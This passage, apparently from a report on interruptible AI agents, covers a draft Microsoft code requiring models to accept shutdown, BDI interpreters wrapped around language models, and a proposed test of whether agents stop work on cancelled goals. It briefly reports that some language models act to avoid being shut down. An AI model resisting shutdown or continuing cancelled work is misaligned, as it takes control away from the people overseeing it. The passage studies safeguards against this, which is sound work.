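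Some developers are also writing requirements that their models let people stop them. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task. The code requires the company's models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, so the draft is not evidence of how its models behave. Researchers have found that some language models act to avoid being shut down.

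### Putting a BDI layer around a language model

If a model can't be relied on to drop a goal, one solution is to keep the goals in a BDI interpreter and use the model for narrower jobs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that the model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules. The program would check a goal before committing to it, perhaps by asking a person, and would follow a plan until something gave it a reason to reconsider.

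*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two systems that combine the approaches. NatBDI keeps the BDI reasoning cycle but stores its beliefs as sentences. To decide whether a plan is applicable, it uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from others. ChatBDI connects a language model to Jason, a conventional interpreter that still manages the agent's intentions.

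How a language model can affect an interruption depends on where in the agent's cycle it is used. Suppose a NatBDI agent has a stop plan that applies when "a person is in danger", and the agent believes "a child is standing behind the truck". AgentSpeak would need a rule connecting the two. NatBDI might connect them without a rule, but it might also miss the connection, and then the stop plan would not be applicable. A programmer could avoid depending on this judgement by giving the stop plan a condition that is always true.

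In a system like ChatBDI, a language model could translate the user's message "leave the README" into an order to drop a particular goal. The interpreter would then abort the intention, run its clean-up and execute none of its remaining steps. The model could still choose the wrong goal, but it would have to choose correctly only once, and the agent could show the user the translation before acting on it. The interpreter also controls only its own steps. If it delegated all of "fix the login bug" to a coding agent as one step, it couldn't prevent that agent from editing the README.

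Researchers have also used language models to write new plans for BDI agents, as the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* describes. A programmer then can't inspect every plan beforehand, as they could with a fixed library. The interpreter could reject any new plan that contains a forbidden action or lacks a clean-up method, but it would have no simple way to check whether the clean-up was adequate.

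There is still little evidence for these hybrids. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) classes them as research prototypes. *Contemporary Agent Technology* credits NatBDI with greater transparency and potentially less retraining when plans change, but neither benefit shows that it stops reliably. A direct test would give a hybrid and an ordinary language-model agent the same tasks, cancel one of several goals at every step, and count how often each agent did any further work on the cancelled goal.
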